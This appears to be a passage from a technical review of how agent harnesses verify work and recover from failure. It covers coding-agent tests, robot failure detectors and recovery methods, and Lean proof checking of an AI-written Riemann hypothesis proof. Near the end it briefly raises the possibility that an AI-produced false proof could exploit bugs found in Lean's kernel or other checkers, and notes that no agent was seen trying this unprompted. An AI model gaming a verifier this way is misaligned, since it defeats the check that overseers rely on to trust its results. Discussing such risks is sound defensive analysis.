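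The choice of tests can also change which method looks best. Ye and colleagues counted a retry as successful if it passed the tests that reveal the bug. When they later ran the full test suites, they found that some of these retries had broken other features. This happened more often when the agent had seen the previous attempt's test results, so that feedback looked less helpful under the full suites.

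Many results in this section come from SWE-bench Verified, a selection of problems that OpenAI released in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, September 2026). Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The overlap with training data makes Lin's comparison harder to interpret, since an agent that remembers a fix has little need to test it. The faulty tests mean that scores can understate agents' performance.

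One alternative is to judge a patch by reading it. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes a checklist, with items such as whether the edit is as small as it should be and whether it meets the issue's requirements. GPT-5 then marks each patch against the checklist without running any code. Using the checklist to choose among 16 patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B for each task gave a correct patch on 54.2% of tasks, compared with 49.0% for tests written by Sonnet 4.5 and 39.6% for a random choice. Unlike hostile self-review, this method uses two stronger models, which may account for much of its success.

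The checklists also flagged problems in patches that passed the official tests. GPT-5 judged 54% of these flagged problems useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. Many of the others required the bug to be fixed in one particular way. Since GPT-5 had also done the marking, someone should check a sample of these judgements by hand.

The coding company Cognition adopted a broader standard in *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), a benchmark that grades a change by whether the project's maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in the comparison that Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). A maintainer would probably reject Qwen's flush patch, which passes its test but leaves the faulty method untouched. But an agent can't ask a maintainer after every edit, so it still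 has to rely on tests while it works. Running those tests on the old code as well takes little extra work and makes them more informative.

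## Noticing failure while a robot is acting

A coding agent can run a test at any time and repeat it on the old code for comparison. A robot has no ready-made test for whether a particular cup is in its gripper, and it can't go back to the scene as it was ten seconds ago. The harness has to rely on cameras, sensors in the joints and gripper, or a person watching to judge whether an action is working, often while the arm is still moving.

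### A slow model and a fast controller

Most of these systems have two layers. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, breaks the task into steps and judges how they went. A faster controller, often a vision-language-action model (VLA), moves the joints. A VLA turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes one that generates actions up to 50 times a second. The division between layers is becoming less strict. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the general-purpose models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 have issued low-level robot commands directly, although frontier models are still worse at handling objects than at other work.

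Suppose a robot carries a box at 0.5 metres per second, and the slow model takes two seconds to answer. When the model reports that the box has fallen, the robot is a metre past the place shown in the picture, and a 50-hertz controller has issued another hundred commands as if the box were still there. If the harness checks only at intervals, the robot can travel as far as

$$d = v\,(\Delta t + L)$$

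before it reacts, where $v$ is its speed, $\Delta t$ the time between checks and $L$ the time the model takes to answer. With a check every five seconds and a two-second reply, that is 3.5 metres, plus the braking distance.

A harness can check more often, use a faster judge, or slow the robot down while waiting for the judge's reply. Researchers worked out the main designs between 2022 and 2024. The success rates from those years are out of date because much stronger models have replaced the ones used then, but a moving robot still travels just as far during a slow reply.

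### Checking after each skill

In *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), a language model chose one skill at a time, such as picking up an object. After each skill ended, the harness recorded in the prompt whether the skill had succeeded, which objects were in view, or both.

Across 120 evaluations in an office kitchen, a mobile robot completed 30.8% of tasks without feedback, 48.7% when an image classifier reported success or failure, and 60.4% when the language model also received a list of objects. People supplied that list, so only the first gain came from automatic perception. When people deliberately disrupted the robot's movements, the version without feedback almost always failed.

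A second robot, an arm that stacked blocks and sorted groceries, got all its feedback automatically, as updated object lists and success reports. The researchers added random errors of a few millimetres to its movements so that it would fail more often. Over ten runs, the success rate was 20% with a single look at the scene before the start, 40% to 45% with one kind of feedback and 90% with both. Without updated object lists, the planner left out objects that had been hidden at the start, and without success reports it did not retry failed grasps.

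If the check misses a success, the robot repeats a step it has already finished, and if it mistakes a failure for a success, the planner continues as if the step had worked. Even a perfect check catches failures late if it runs only after the step ends. A robot that drops a box halfway across a room still walks to the other side before the check detects the drop.

### Checking during the skill

In *DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the planner writes down conditions that must hold during each skill. While the robot walks to a table with a box, for example, it must still be holding the box. Every 0.2 seconds, a small vision-language model checks whether each condition holds, which takes less than 0.1 seconds. If one doesn't, the harness aborts the skill and the planner chooses again. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second would travel at most 15 centimetres before reacting.

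They compared this with Inner Monologue, including a version with perfect feedback, on a simulated humanoid. The table gives success rates at the highest level of disturbance, and completion times where reported.

| Task | Inner Monologue | Inner Monologue, perfect feedback | DoReMi | DoReMi, retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | 40% | 40% | 90% | 90% (34 s) |
| Carry a box | 46% | 96% (61 s) | 94% | 96% (37 s) |
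| Collect food | 21% | 96% (46 s) | 37% | 91% (35 s) |

Checks in the perfect-feedback column are always accurate, so the column shows the effect of timing alone. If the robot drops a box, a late check wastes time, but the robot can still go back. Even a perfect check at the end of the skill is too late to avoid an obstacle, because the robot has already walked into it.

In simulated block stacking, with placement errors of up to three centimetres and random drops, DoReMi succeeded in 55% of 48 episodes and Inner Monologue in 34%. Runs longer than 20 seconds counted as failures, so part of DoReMi's advantage comes from finishing faster.

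The food task was harder because the scene contained many objects. The original detector raised false alarms on 27 of 105 images in which the condition held, and missed 8 of 33 violations. After retraining on only 128 labelled images, it raised 6 false alarms and missed 1 violation.

Frequent checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly reports a violation with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

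$$1-(1-f)^n$$

A detector that checks five times per second makes 50 checks during a ten-second skill. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the detector would interrupt about 40% of runs in which nothing was wrong. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster because consecutive camera images look alike, so interruptions are rarer but longer. An interrupted run can still succeed, since the planner can restart the same skill.

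A harness can wait for several signals before it acts. In *RMBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot tasks that require memory, a small classifier must signal eight times that a step has ended before the robot moves on. At DoReMi's rate, eight checks would span 1.4 seconds, in which a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second would travel another 70 centimetres.

On a real humanoid, DoReMi's models ran in the cloud and communicated with the robot only once a second. The robot completed 90% of food tasks and 80% of stacking tasks with the retrained detector, compared with 20% of each without retraining. Guo and colleagues don't report the number of trials. The scores are all multiples of 10%, which would be consistent with ten trials per task. That would be enough to show that retraining helped, but too few to measure by how much.

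Some conditions can be checked during the movement without a model. *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) turns conditions into programs that measure distances and angles between parts of the scene in real time. In one example, a robot has to carry a pan with a lobster in it to the stove without losing the lobster. One check measures the pan's tilt, so the robot can level the pan before anything falls. Another measures the distance between the pan and the lobster, to detect when the lobster is already out. The robot needs both because the heat makes the lobster jump, which can't be predicted from the pan's angle.

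The slow work of choosing what to measure can then happen before the arm moves. But Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* that reducing images to symbols or code can lose the fine visual detail that reveals a subtle failure. Such a monitor also checks only the conditions that a person or model specified in advance.

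### Keeping a fallback within reach

AESOP, the system in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), uses a fast detector to flag anything unusual and a slower language model to decide whether it matters. While the language model runs, the controller moves the robot so that a safe fallback will still be possible when the model finishes.

The researchers demonstrated this with a four-propeller drone. When the detector raised an alarm, the drone descended and slowed. In one flight, the model judged the anomaly harmless, and the drone continued to its goal. In another, the model judged the anomaly dangerous, and the drone landed in a recovery area. A comparison controller also planned for a fallback but did not account for the time the model took to answer. By the time the model answered, the possible recoveries had changed, and the controller could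 not ensure a safe one.

When the researchers varied the moment of the anomaly, AESOP reached its chosen landing area every time. The design is meant to ensure this, but it protects only against a late answer. If the model wrongly classifies a danger as harmless, the drone flies on. By the same principle, the robot with the box must be able to stop safely at any point along the next metre, not only where it is when the alarm sounds. If it halves its speed while it waits, that distance falls to half a metre.

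### Explaining the failure afterwards

Explaining a failure is less urgent than deciding whether to stop. *REFLECT* (2023) converts a robot's sensor data into a summary at several levels of detail, then asks a language model step by step what went wrong. A planner uses the explanation to write a corrected plan. These explanations resemble Reflexion's written lessons, but they start from sensor data, and the summary has to preserve whatever reveals the cause. If it leaves out a grasp that slipped for a moment, the language model can't find the slip.

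REFLECT also provides a collection of failed runs in simulation and on real robots. This is useful because most robot datasets consist largely of successes, and causing failures on purpose is slow and can be unsafe.

### Detectors trained on failures

Two recent projects create failures from successful runs instead. For *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of more than 36,000 examples this way, with equal numbers of successes and failures. In a simulator, they changed the robot's actions so that the gripper stayed open, missed the object, took the wrong one or put it in the wrong place. They could not change the movements in real recordings, so they paired a recording with a different instruction, or replaced the final image with the first so that nothing seemed to have happened. They also altered written plans by removing steps, swapping their order, or introducing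 wrong objects, wrong destinations or contradictions.

Guardian is an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on this dataset. It compares images from before and after a step, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict on whether the step succeeded. The table shows its accuracy on three sets of real recordings, alongside that of GPT-4o without special training.

| Test set | Kind of error | Examples | GPT-4o | Guardian |
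|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFail | Execution | 153 | 80% | 86% |
| RoboFail | Planning | 30 | 67% | 70% |
| UR5-Fail | Execution | 140 | 77% | 77% |
| UR5-Fail | Planning | 140 | 85% | 89% |
| RoboVQA | Execution | 357 | 79% | 85% |

Guardian has a modest lead over GPT-4o, a general model that is now old, and on RoboFail's plans the lead is one example. In one of its errors, Guardian accepted a grasp although the robot had failed to pick up the plate.

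The effect on a working robot was larger. Pacaud and colleagues had an arm pack food, arrange fruit and stack cups, with up to three retries whenever the verifier reported a failure. In half of the runs, a person moved or swapped objects while the arm was working. These are the totals over the three tasks:

| Verifier | Successes without interference, out of 60 | Successes with interference, out of 60 |
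|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| The same base model without failure training | 28 | 25 |
| Trained on failures, immediate verdict | 41 | 33 |
| Guardian, which reasons before its verdict | 44 | 38 |

The untrained verifier helped when most runs were failing and seems to have hurt when most were succeeding, as the break-even rule for revision predicts. The drop from 34 to 28 could be due to chance, but it appeared in all three tasks.

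Guardian takes 4.3 seconds to reason through each check, during which a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels more than two metres. A version that learned from written reasoning but answers immediately takes 0.68 seconds, during which the robot travels 34 centimetres. This version was only two points less accurate on execution errors and one point less accurate on planning errors, so it is probably the better choice if the robot can't stop for each check. Accuracy on execution errors was 83% with separate camera images and 74% with the images combined in a single grid.

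In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) focused on a different failure, in which the robot performs a sensible action other than the one it was told to perform. It might rotate the pink block right when told to rotate it left. To create examples of this failure, they paired successful recordings with instructions for similar tasks. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model and added small classifiers at three of its internal layers. The classifiers and the model vote on whether the robot failed.

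I-FailSense judged 91% of runs correctly in the simulator it was trained on, compared with 69% for Qwen2.5-VL, a larger model without this training. It also detected 89% of failures in a second simulator, most of which were control errors such as dropped objects. But this test contained no successful runs, so a detector that labeled every run a failure would have scored 100%.

Real recordings were much harder. With training only in simulation, accuracy was 62% at best, and I-FailSense accepted 32% of the runs that matched their instructions. In a correction loop, it would have sent about two-thirds of correct runs back for correction. Retraining the classifiers on real recordings raised accuracy to 74%, about the same as the 75% that Qwen2.5-VL reached without that retraining. When Pacaud and colleagues tested the released model on their own three test sets, its scores were mostly close to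 chance.

### Self-refinement applied to video

ARMOR, Qi and colleagues' failure detector, applies Self-Refine's method to robot video instead of text. The model produces a verdict on whether the robot in a recording failed, along with an explanation. The harness then adds both to the next prompt, and the model revises them using the same video. The model gets no new evidence, so this is intrinsic self-correction of a judgement.

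The harness runs several of these sequences in parallel and picks the one in which the model is most confident. It stops when another round no longer raises that confidence. It measures confidence by entropy, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on one answer.

Training had two stages. The model first learned from labelled examples, including some that supplied a correct verdict or explanation as the earlier answer, and then practised revising its own output. Most recordings had only a label of success or failure, which system logs easily provide, and a smaller number had written explanations.

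On failures from the simulator RLBench, they compared versions with and without each part:

| Version | Correct verdicts | Explanation score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 89.7% | 0.460 |
| Refinement without training for it | 80.3% | 0.488 |
| Full ARMOR | 91.7% | 0.718 |

Adding the loop from Self-Refine without training lowered the accuracy of the verdicts by more than nine points, much as it did for answers to mathematics problems. With training, the verdicts were only two points more accurate than with no refinement. The explanations improved substantially, as scored by another language model that compared them with a reference. Most of that gain came in the first round of revision.

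Full ARMOR reached 99.0% on a second set of simulated failures, but only 73.3% and 72.5% on two sets from real warehouses. Claude 3.7, given three worked examples, scored 65% on both warehouse sets. The warehouse scores are the better guide to practical use because failures there are more varied than the simulated ones, which come from a fixed list of faults.

ARMOR is too slow for a moving robot. Even on eight data-centre processors, a first answer takes about 8 seconds and three rounds of revision take 11, and in 11 seconds the robot with the box would travel 5.5 metres. ARMOR is better suited to explaining a failure once the robot has stopped, and its main gain is in explanation anyway.

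### Deciding that a step is finished

A planner also has to detect when a step is complete so that it can give the next instruction. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of doing this in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, keeping the planner and the VLA the same. They ran 200 trials on each of 15 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot.

| When the planner takes over again | Short tasks | Long tasks | Tasks with indirect instructions |
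|---|---|---|---|
| After a time it predicted in advance | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |
| Every eight seconds | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| When a separate detector reports success | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |

The planner's own estimate of how long a step would take was the worst option on long tasks, behind even a fixed timer. The planner made that estimate without seeing the result, and a VLA may need one attempt or three, so this doesn't show that a model is a poor judge of its own plan. The detector was a vision-language model that also received simulator data on which objects were touching, an advantage no real robot has. It could therefore confirm that a cup had left the table and was in contact with the gripper.

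In another test, on a real robot, a system using a detector without this information placed 12 of 15 fruits on the right plates, compared with 9 of 15 for a simpler system on a timer. The two systems differed in several other ways, so the three extra fruits can't be credited to the detector.

A detector does not have to be perfect. Performance did not fall when Hu and colleagues deliberately corrupted 10% of its verdicts. At higher rates, false reports of success severely reduced performance because the planner moved on to the next step too soon. Missed successes did less harm, but the errors in this experiment were independent of each other, so the next check usually corrected them. A real detector with a poor view of the object could keep missing the same success. The study also assumed that response time did not matter and that only the robot changed the scene.

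Other systems from 2026 are designed to query the slow model less often and with easier questions. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) calls the vision-language model only when the state of the gripper and arm suggests that something has happened, and the queries are about states, such as whether the cup is on the shelf, rather than actions. It also checks only the last state before the robot drives to another place, since a false success there could make all the following steps fail. *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of long manipulation tasks, tests an even simpler trigger that moves to the next step when the gripper opens after being closed for a while. This uses no model time, but it detects only that an attempt has ended, since the gripper also opens when it puts the cup in the wrong place.

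Some failures produce no event because the robot keeps moving without making progress. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a vision-language model regularly checks for progress while the VLA works. The harness counts progress if the estimated distance to the target falls at least two centimetres below its previous minimum, or if the vision-language model confirms that a phase is complete. If too long passes without progress, the harness raises an alert, and the vision-language model may give the VLA a more specific instruction.

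The controller can also learn to signal completion itself. *SEES* (2026) adds a small output to a trained VLA for this purpose and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It wrongly signaled success in 3.3% of runs, compared with 17.7% for Qwen3-VL-32B, a general vision-language model that judged the same runs. The signal comes from the model already moving the robot, so it avoids a separate call to a slow judge. The researchers caution that the comparison does not show that the robot completes more multi-step tasks.

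## Recovering after a robot has failed

A robot has to start its second attempt from whatever state the first one left behind, whereas a language model rewriting an answer still has the same question. If the cup has rolled to the edge of the table, a plan that begins by reaching for the middle no longer works, and the agent needs a new plan from the current state.

Recovery can have its own goal of making the rest of the task possible again. *RecoveryChaining* (2024) trains a robot to get from a failed state to one where an ordinary skill works. If a book slips in the gripper on its way to a shelf, the robot has to regrasp it before the placing skill can run. In an example from *Recova* (2026), a robot lets go of a ring at an angle, and the ring catches on the tip of a peg instead of sliding down. The robot has to free the ring before it can finish the stack.

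After a failure, an agent can repeat the skill, replan the remaining steps, make a corrective movement or rewrite the program that drives the robot. Which of these helps depends on the cause. Suppose an arm has to put a mug on a shelf. The mug is too wide for the gripper, so the arm must hold it by the handle. But the gripper has come down two centimetres to the left of the handle.

### Repeating the skill

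After failing to grasp a mug by its handle, a robot arm can open its gripper, lift, look again and retry. This works if the miss was bad luck, such as a noisy estimate of the mug's position. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three will succeed 87.5% of the time. But attempts with a shared cause of failure are not independent. A program that aims at the centre of the mug will miss the handle on every retry. A failed attempt can also make the next one harder by pushing the mug against a wall.

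Retrying helps most when something outside the robot caused the failure. Pacaud and colleagues tested an arm that could respond to failure only by retrying, and this helped most when people moved the objects while the arm was working.

Recovery attempts also take time. In one suite of simulated tasks used for *DynaHarness* (2026), an episode ends after 300 control steps, and picking up and placing one object takes about 230. An arm that drops the object late in the episode does not have enough steps left to try again. *RESETTLE* (2026) describes runs that failed this way because the robot started to recover too late to finish.

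### Replanning the remaining steps

If a robot's gripper has pushed a mug against a box and the handle is now out of reach, the planner has to add a step, such as moving the box or turning the mug.

Whether a robot's skill succeeds depends partly on the state it starts from. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots, cites a study in which one picking skill succeeded in 96.5% of isolated tests. When an agent chained such skills together on ten simulated household tasks, it completed only 19.5% of the planned steps on average. A major reason was that earlier skills left the scene in states unlike those that later skills normally started from.

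BATON, another system in the survey, checks whether the scene is ready before each skill and restores the scene if the previous step disturbed it. Its average success rate on 26 long simulated tasks was 63.5%, compared with 23.1% for a baseline with the same models and exploration budget. On two placing tasks with a physical arm, BATON succeeded in 47.5% of trials and the baseline in 27.5%.

Replanning normally means waiting for the slow model. AgentChord avoids this wait by preparing for failures before the robot moves. Dong and colleagues describe a system in which a language model draws up a graph of the task that includes recovery branches for the failures it predicts. When one of these failures occurs, monitoring code selects the matching branch and an optimiser computes the movement. If the task is to pick up a mug, one branch might cover an empty gripper and another a mug lying on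 its side. In real tasks with deliberate disturbances, AgentChord finished sooner than Code-as-Monitor, which calls the model again after a failure. Neither branch would help if the mug were wedged against a box, so the harness must still be able to call the slow model for a new plan.

*RoboMonitor* (2026) tested predefined recoveries on a narrow physical task, packing reels. The robot failed 18 times in 40 trials. The monitor detected 15 of these failures, and the predefined recovery worked in 13 of those cases. In a simulated toolbox-sorting task, all 11 attempted recoveries worked.

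*FRAMES* (2026), a system for humanoid robots, chooses how to recover only after a step has failed. A model receives the failed step and the evidence of failure, and may retry with other settings, change the approach, release an unstable grip or look again. When no available skill can fix a failure, *Recova* has a person demonstrate the recovery.

### Moving the gripper two centimetres

A vision-language model may correctly report that the gripper is too far to the left, but the robot can correct the error only if some component can turn that report into a movement. A planner may have no skill for a small sideways shift, and a VLA trained on instructions such as "pick up the mug" may not respond to a comment about alignment. The report also doesn't specify how far to move.

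Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *FailSafe*, trained a model to output the movement itself. A correction consists of seven numbers, covering the gripper's position, its rotation and whether it is open or closed. It is the difference between the pose the gripper should have and the pose it has:

$$\Delta A = P_{\text{correct}} - P_{\text{deviated}}$$

For the mug, this would be two centimetres to the right and little or no change in the other numbers.

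The training examples came from successful simulator runs that were altered by shifting the gripper, rotating it or making it stall at one stage. If the task then failed, poses from the failed run were paired with poses from the successful one. The task was replayed with each correction inserted, and only corrections that led to success were kept. The resulting 131,000 pairs of failures and corrections were used with failure-free examples to train a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. Every ten steps, this model takes over from the vision-language-action (VLA) model controlling the robot, applies a correction if it detects a failure, and hands control back.

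They tested it with three VLAs on picking up, pushing and stacking cubes in simulation. The last column is calculated from the success rates.

| VLA | Success alone | Success with corrections | Extra successes, out of 75 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 78.7% | 82.7% | 3 |
| OpenVLA | 14.7% | 37.3% | 17 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.7% | 98.7% | 6 |

The weakest VLA gained the most, while a gain of three runs could easily be chance. In one example, the arm had almost stopped moving, which never happened in the VLA's own training data, and a few small nudges were enough for it to continue. The corrections also helped OpenVLA-OFT with unfamiliar objects, raising success from 53.3% to 70.7%, and with a different arm, from 85.3% to 92.0%. They added 4 to 9 seconds to a run, mostly because the simulator had to replan the motion.

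Lin and colleagues also compared how well models diagnose failures with how well they correct them. GPT-4o judged correctly whether a run was failing in 70% of cases, but about 76% of the test cases were failures, so a model that always reported a failure would have scored higher. GPT-4o named the right type of error in only 20% of cases. The similarity between its corrections and the right ones was 0.01, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, so its corrections would have been useless on any robot. The researchers' own model scored 91%, 84% and 0.65, an unsurprising lead because it had trained on these three tasks.

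The method corrects how the gripper moves, and does not help if the robot picks up the wrong object. It was also trained on artificial failures. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) is a harder test, with recovery scenarios built from real failures by robot models. In the mug example, nudging the gripper works as long as the mug is still standing where it was, but the arm needs a new plan once the mug has fallen over.

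### Rewriting the program

If a robot's program wrongly aims the gripper at the centre of a mug, nudging the gripper fixes one grasp, but the next attempt will miss again. An agent that can edit the program can correct the target for later attempts.

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent writes, runs and repairs robot programs. For every call to a perception, planning or control function, the system records the inputs, the outputs, any error and, where possible, images from just before and after. If a robot failed to pick up a mug, for example, the record could show that the perception call found the mug correctly but the grasp call received the mug's centre as the target. The agent would then change the target to the handle and run the program again.

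In one simulated task, a robot had to pick up a radio from a table but never reached it. The record showed that the robot had located the radio, and that the navigation function had returned a planning error each time. The chosen stopping point was within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, where the planner's collision rules did not allow the robot to stand. The agent wrote a routine that tried other directions of approach, and the robot then picked up the radio. If the agent had known only that the task had failed, it could not have worked out whether to change the perception, the navigation or the grasp.

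ASPIRE can also search by testing several different programs at once, which helps when an agent keeps patching the same bad strategy. On LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with moved objects and altered goals, the success rate with Claude Opus 4.6 was 14% for the basic system, 62% with the execution records and 72% when the search was added. Li and colleagues credit the rise to 62% to the records together with the skill library, so the records' own contribution is hard to isolate. On a task where one robot arm hands an object to the other, ASPIRE succeeded in 92% of trials, compared with 20% for CaP-Agent0, an earlier coding agent that wrote a new program for each trial and could retry.

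ASPIRE keeps a skill library of repairs that worked. Each entry describes the failure, when the repair applies and what to do, sometimes with code. ASPIRE adds an entry only after another agent has reproduced the success. With entries from 90 short tasks, it solved 31% of longer tasks without debugging, compared with about 5% with an empty library.

Three skills from simulation also helped on a physical two-armed robot with different control software. The agent still had to debug its programs there. The table compares its work with and without the relevant skill.

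| Physical task | Success without the skill | Success with it | Tokens used without it | Tokens used with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 9 million | 5 million |
| Lift a drink can | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 62 million | 7 million |
| Open and push a drawer | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 335 million | 82 million |

Success also depends heavily on the model. On one part of LIBERO-PRO, the success rate rose from 56% with Opus 4.6 to 99% with Opus 5.5 when nothing else changed. Lu and colleagues describe a task in which the robot must put a book under a shelf that is too low for its hand to fit while holding the book upright. Opus 4.6's program carried the book above the cabinet and stalled. Opus 5.5's program knocked the book flat and pushed it under the shelf, which worked in 68% of trials.

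A program is still limited to the functions and sensors available to it. In a test that Li and colleagues describe, Claude Fable 5 wrote programs for a physical robot arm to open a drawer and turn a door handle. With force readings, the programs succeeded in all ten trials of each task. Without the readings, they opened the drawer in four trials and turned the handle in one.

These repairs normally happen between attempts, in a simulator that can restore the scene. VLCP, a system in the same survey, instead rewrites its control program while the task is running. It succeeded in 35.1% of simulated episodes, compared with 3.5% when it could call the model only once. It recovered in 27.3% of episodes where a grasp failed. A physical arm can use this method only if it can hold still safely while the model rewrites the program.

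Repairs can cause regressions, as in other software. *DynaHarness* reports a change that was accepted after a test on the tasks it was meant to fix. The full test then showed 79 fewer successes in 100 stove episodes, and the change was reverted.

### Managing a fixed VLA

Many systems from 2026 call the vision-language-action (VLA) model as a tool without changing its weights. The harness sets the VLA's instructions and how long it runs, then determines whether it succeeded and what to do next.

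The reported gains from systems that mainly check and retry are modest, according to figures collected by Li and colleagues. RoboDuo has one VLA attempt the task and a second take over if a check fails, with up to three retries each. On LIBERO-PRO, it raised success from 32.1% to 39.3%. PhyAgentOS raised success from 17.6% to 26.8% on simulated kitchen tasks, but some of that gain may come from its verifier overruling reports that a task was unfinished.

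Pigey and Harness VLA also give the planner other ways to move the arm, such as grasping and placing functions that compute their motion from geometry. Pigey's score rose from 12.8% to 53.3%, and Harness VLA's from 50.0% to 82.4%. These systems differ in their models and test conditions, so the comparison with RoboDuo is only suggestive. Harness VLA needs a capable planner. *DynaHarness* reports that it scored 6.0% with the small model Qwen3-VL-4B, below the 16.2% that the VLA scored alone.

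*DynaHarness* tests the same question within one system. Qwen3-VL-4B proposes a skill, and ordinary code checks twice a second whether the skill can run and whether it is making progress. The code can refuse a skill, substitute another, start a recovery movement or request a new plan. The researchers removed parts of the system and ran each version on 800 simulated episodes from LIBERO-PRO.

| Version | Success |
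|---|---|
| Full system | 74.0% |
| No recovery skills or interventions | 73.1% |
| Only retries and reruns of the plan after a failure | 63.9% |
| No contact skills based on geometry | 16.6% |
| VLA alone | 16.2% |

Seven contact skills, for actions such as turning a knob or opening a drawer, account for almost all of the gain over the VLA. Switching skills and replanning added ten points over fixed retries. The special recovery movements added less than one point, which could be chance.

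In one episode, the robot had to push a plate to the front of a stove. The harness blocked the pushing skill because the gripper was too narrow, and had the arm carry the plate instead. Detecting the problem would not have been enough if the robot had lacked a carrying skill. Failed episodes typically continued long after their last progress, but when the researchers replaced that unproductive stretch with another response, 22 episodes succeeded only with the change and 14 only without it, which is not a significant difference.

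The system never called its vision-language-action model in 570 of 770 recorded episodes, and it succeeded in 96.7% of those 570. However, the simulator supplied the object positions and the signal that a task was complete. On a physical arm with cameras, the system succeeded in seven to nine of ten trials on each of four simple tasks, with no other system for comparison.

### Letting a general model move the arm

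A general model that commands the gripper directly can act on its own diagnosis. If it sees that the gripper is two centimetres too far left, it can move the gripper two centimetres to the right. Most of Dong and colleagues' detailed results for this kind of control are for GPT-6 Astra rather than Fable 5.

On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, Astra completed 22.5% of tasks in September 2026. It beat all 40 robot policies on the leaderboard, the best of which completed 19.3%, but trailed on tasks that need precision. In a later test, Astra completed 81.9% with up to ten times the normal step limit, though a robot in a workplace may not have that much time. The extra steps alone roughly tripled its success rate, because it noticed failed actions and tried again.

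A misaligned grasp is mainly a problem of precision, and one remedy is to let the model correct its aim before the arm moves. In a system called VIA, the model places a virtual gripper in the scene, inspects its position and adjusts it. When reaching for a mug, for example, the model could see that the virtual gripper was beside the handle and shift it without touching anything. On six simulated tasks, this method raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 25.0% to 73.3%.

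The other components are also still useful when a model can control the robot directly. In EBench, a test of 510 simulated episodes, Astra succeeded in 46.7% of episodes by itself and in 53.0% or 56.0% when it could call one of two trained policies. Li and colleagues also report results from SO-101 Bench, where GPT-6.1 Sol attempted the same 60 episodes with different means of control. It succeeded in 21 by commanding the gripper directly, in 40 by writing code, and in 51 when its code handed the grasps to a VLA. The VLA alone succeeded in 32. The direct version used a different harness, so the gap between 21 and 40 may not be due to the code alone. The gain from 40 to 51 is better evidence that a model that can decide where an object should go still benefits from a controller that is good at picking it up.

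## Checking research done by computer

Research done entirely on a computer avoids the robot's main problem, because the harness can restore the exact starting state and rerun an experiment. Deciding whether a result is right is harder, because an open research question has no known answer to compare it with. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a program can check a finished proof completely, but no program can do this for a simulation study or a machine-learning experiment.

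### How a proof checker reports an error

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* that recent AI models let mathematicians verify their own papers this way. Much of Lean's appeal comes from Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

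A Lean file states a theorem and then proves it in steps. At each step, Lean tracks what remains to be proved, called the goal, and the facts available so far. If a step doesn't follow from those facts, Lean marks the line and returns an error message. The error might be that a cited fact doesn't exist, that it proves something other than the goal, or that part of the goal is still unproved. The agent rewrites the line and runs the check again.

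Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) shows such an error in a proof that no rational number squares to 2. The proof writes the number as a fraction and cites a library fact to show that the numerator and denominator have no common factor. Lean underlines that line in red. The claim is true because Lean stores rational numbers in lowest terms, so the error is in the justification.

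A Lean error means only that the argument as written fails. The theorem may still be true, and the overall strategy may still work. But the feedback is exact and always current. Revision is also unusually safe, because an agent can split a proof into separately stated lemmas and rewrite the proof of one without breaking the others, as long as it doesn't change the statements.

### Certifying 17 million lines in a day

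On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the Lean proof without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers also accepted an exported copy of the proof that could not run hidden code. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

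Lean normally relies on one small program, the kernel, to check every proof. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people then found several in the kernel and in other checkers. A false proof could in principle exploit such a bug, although Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked. Running several checkers reduces the risk because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

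### What the checker leaves to people

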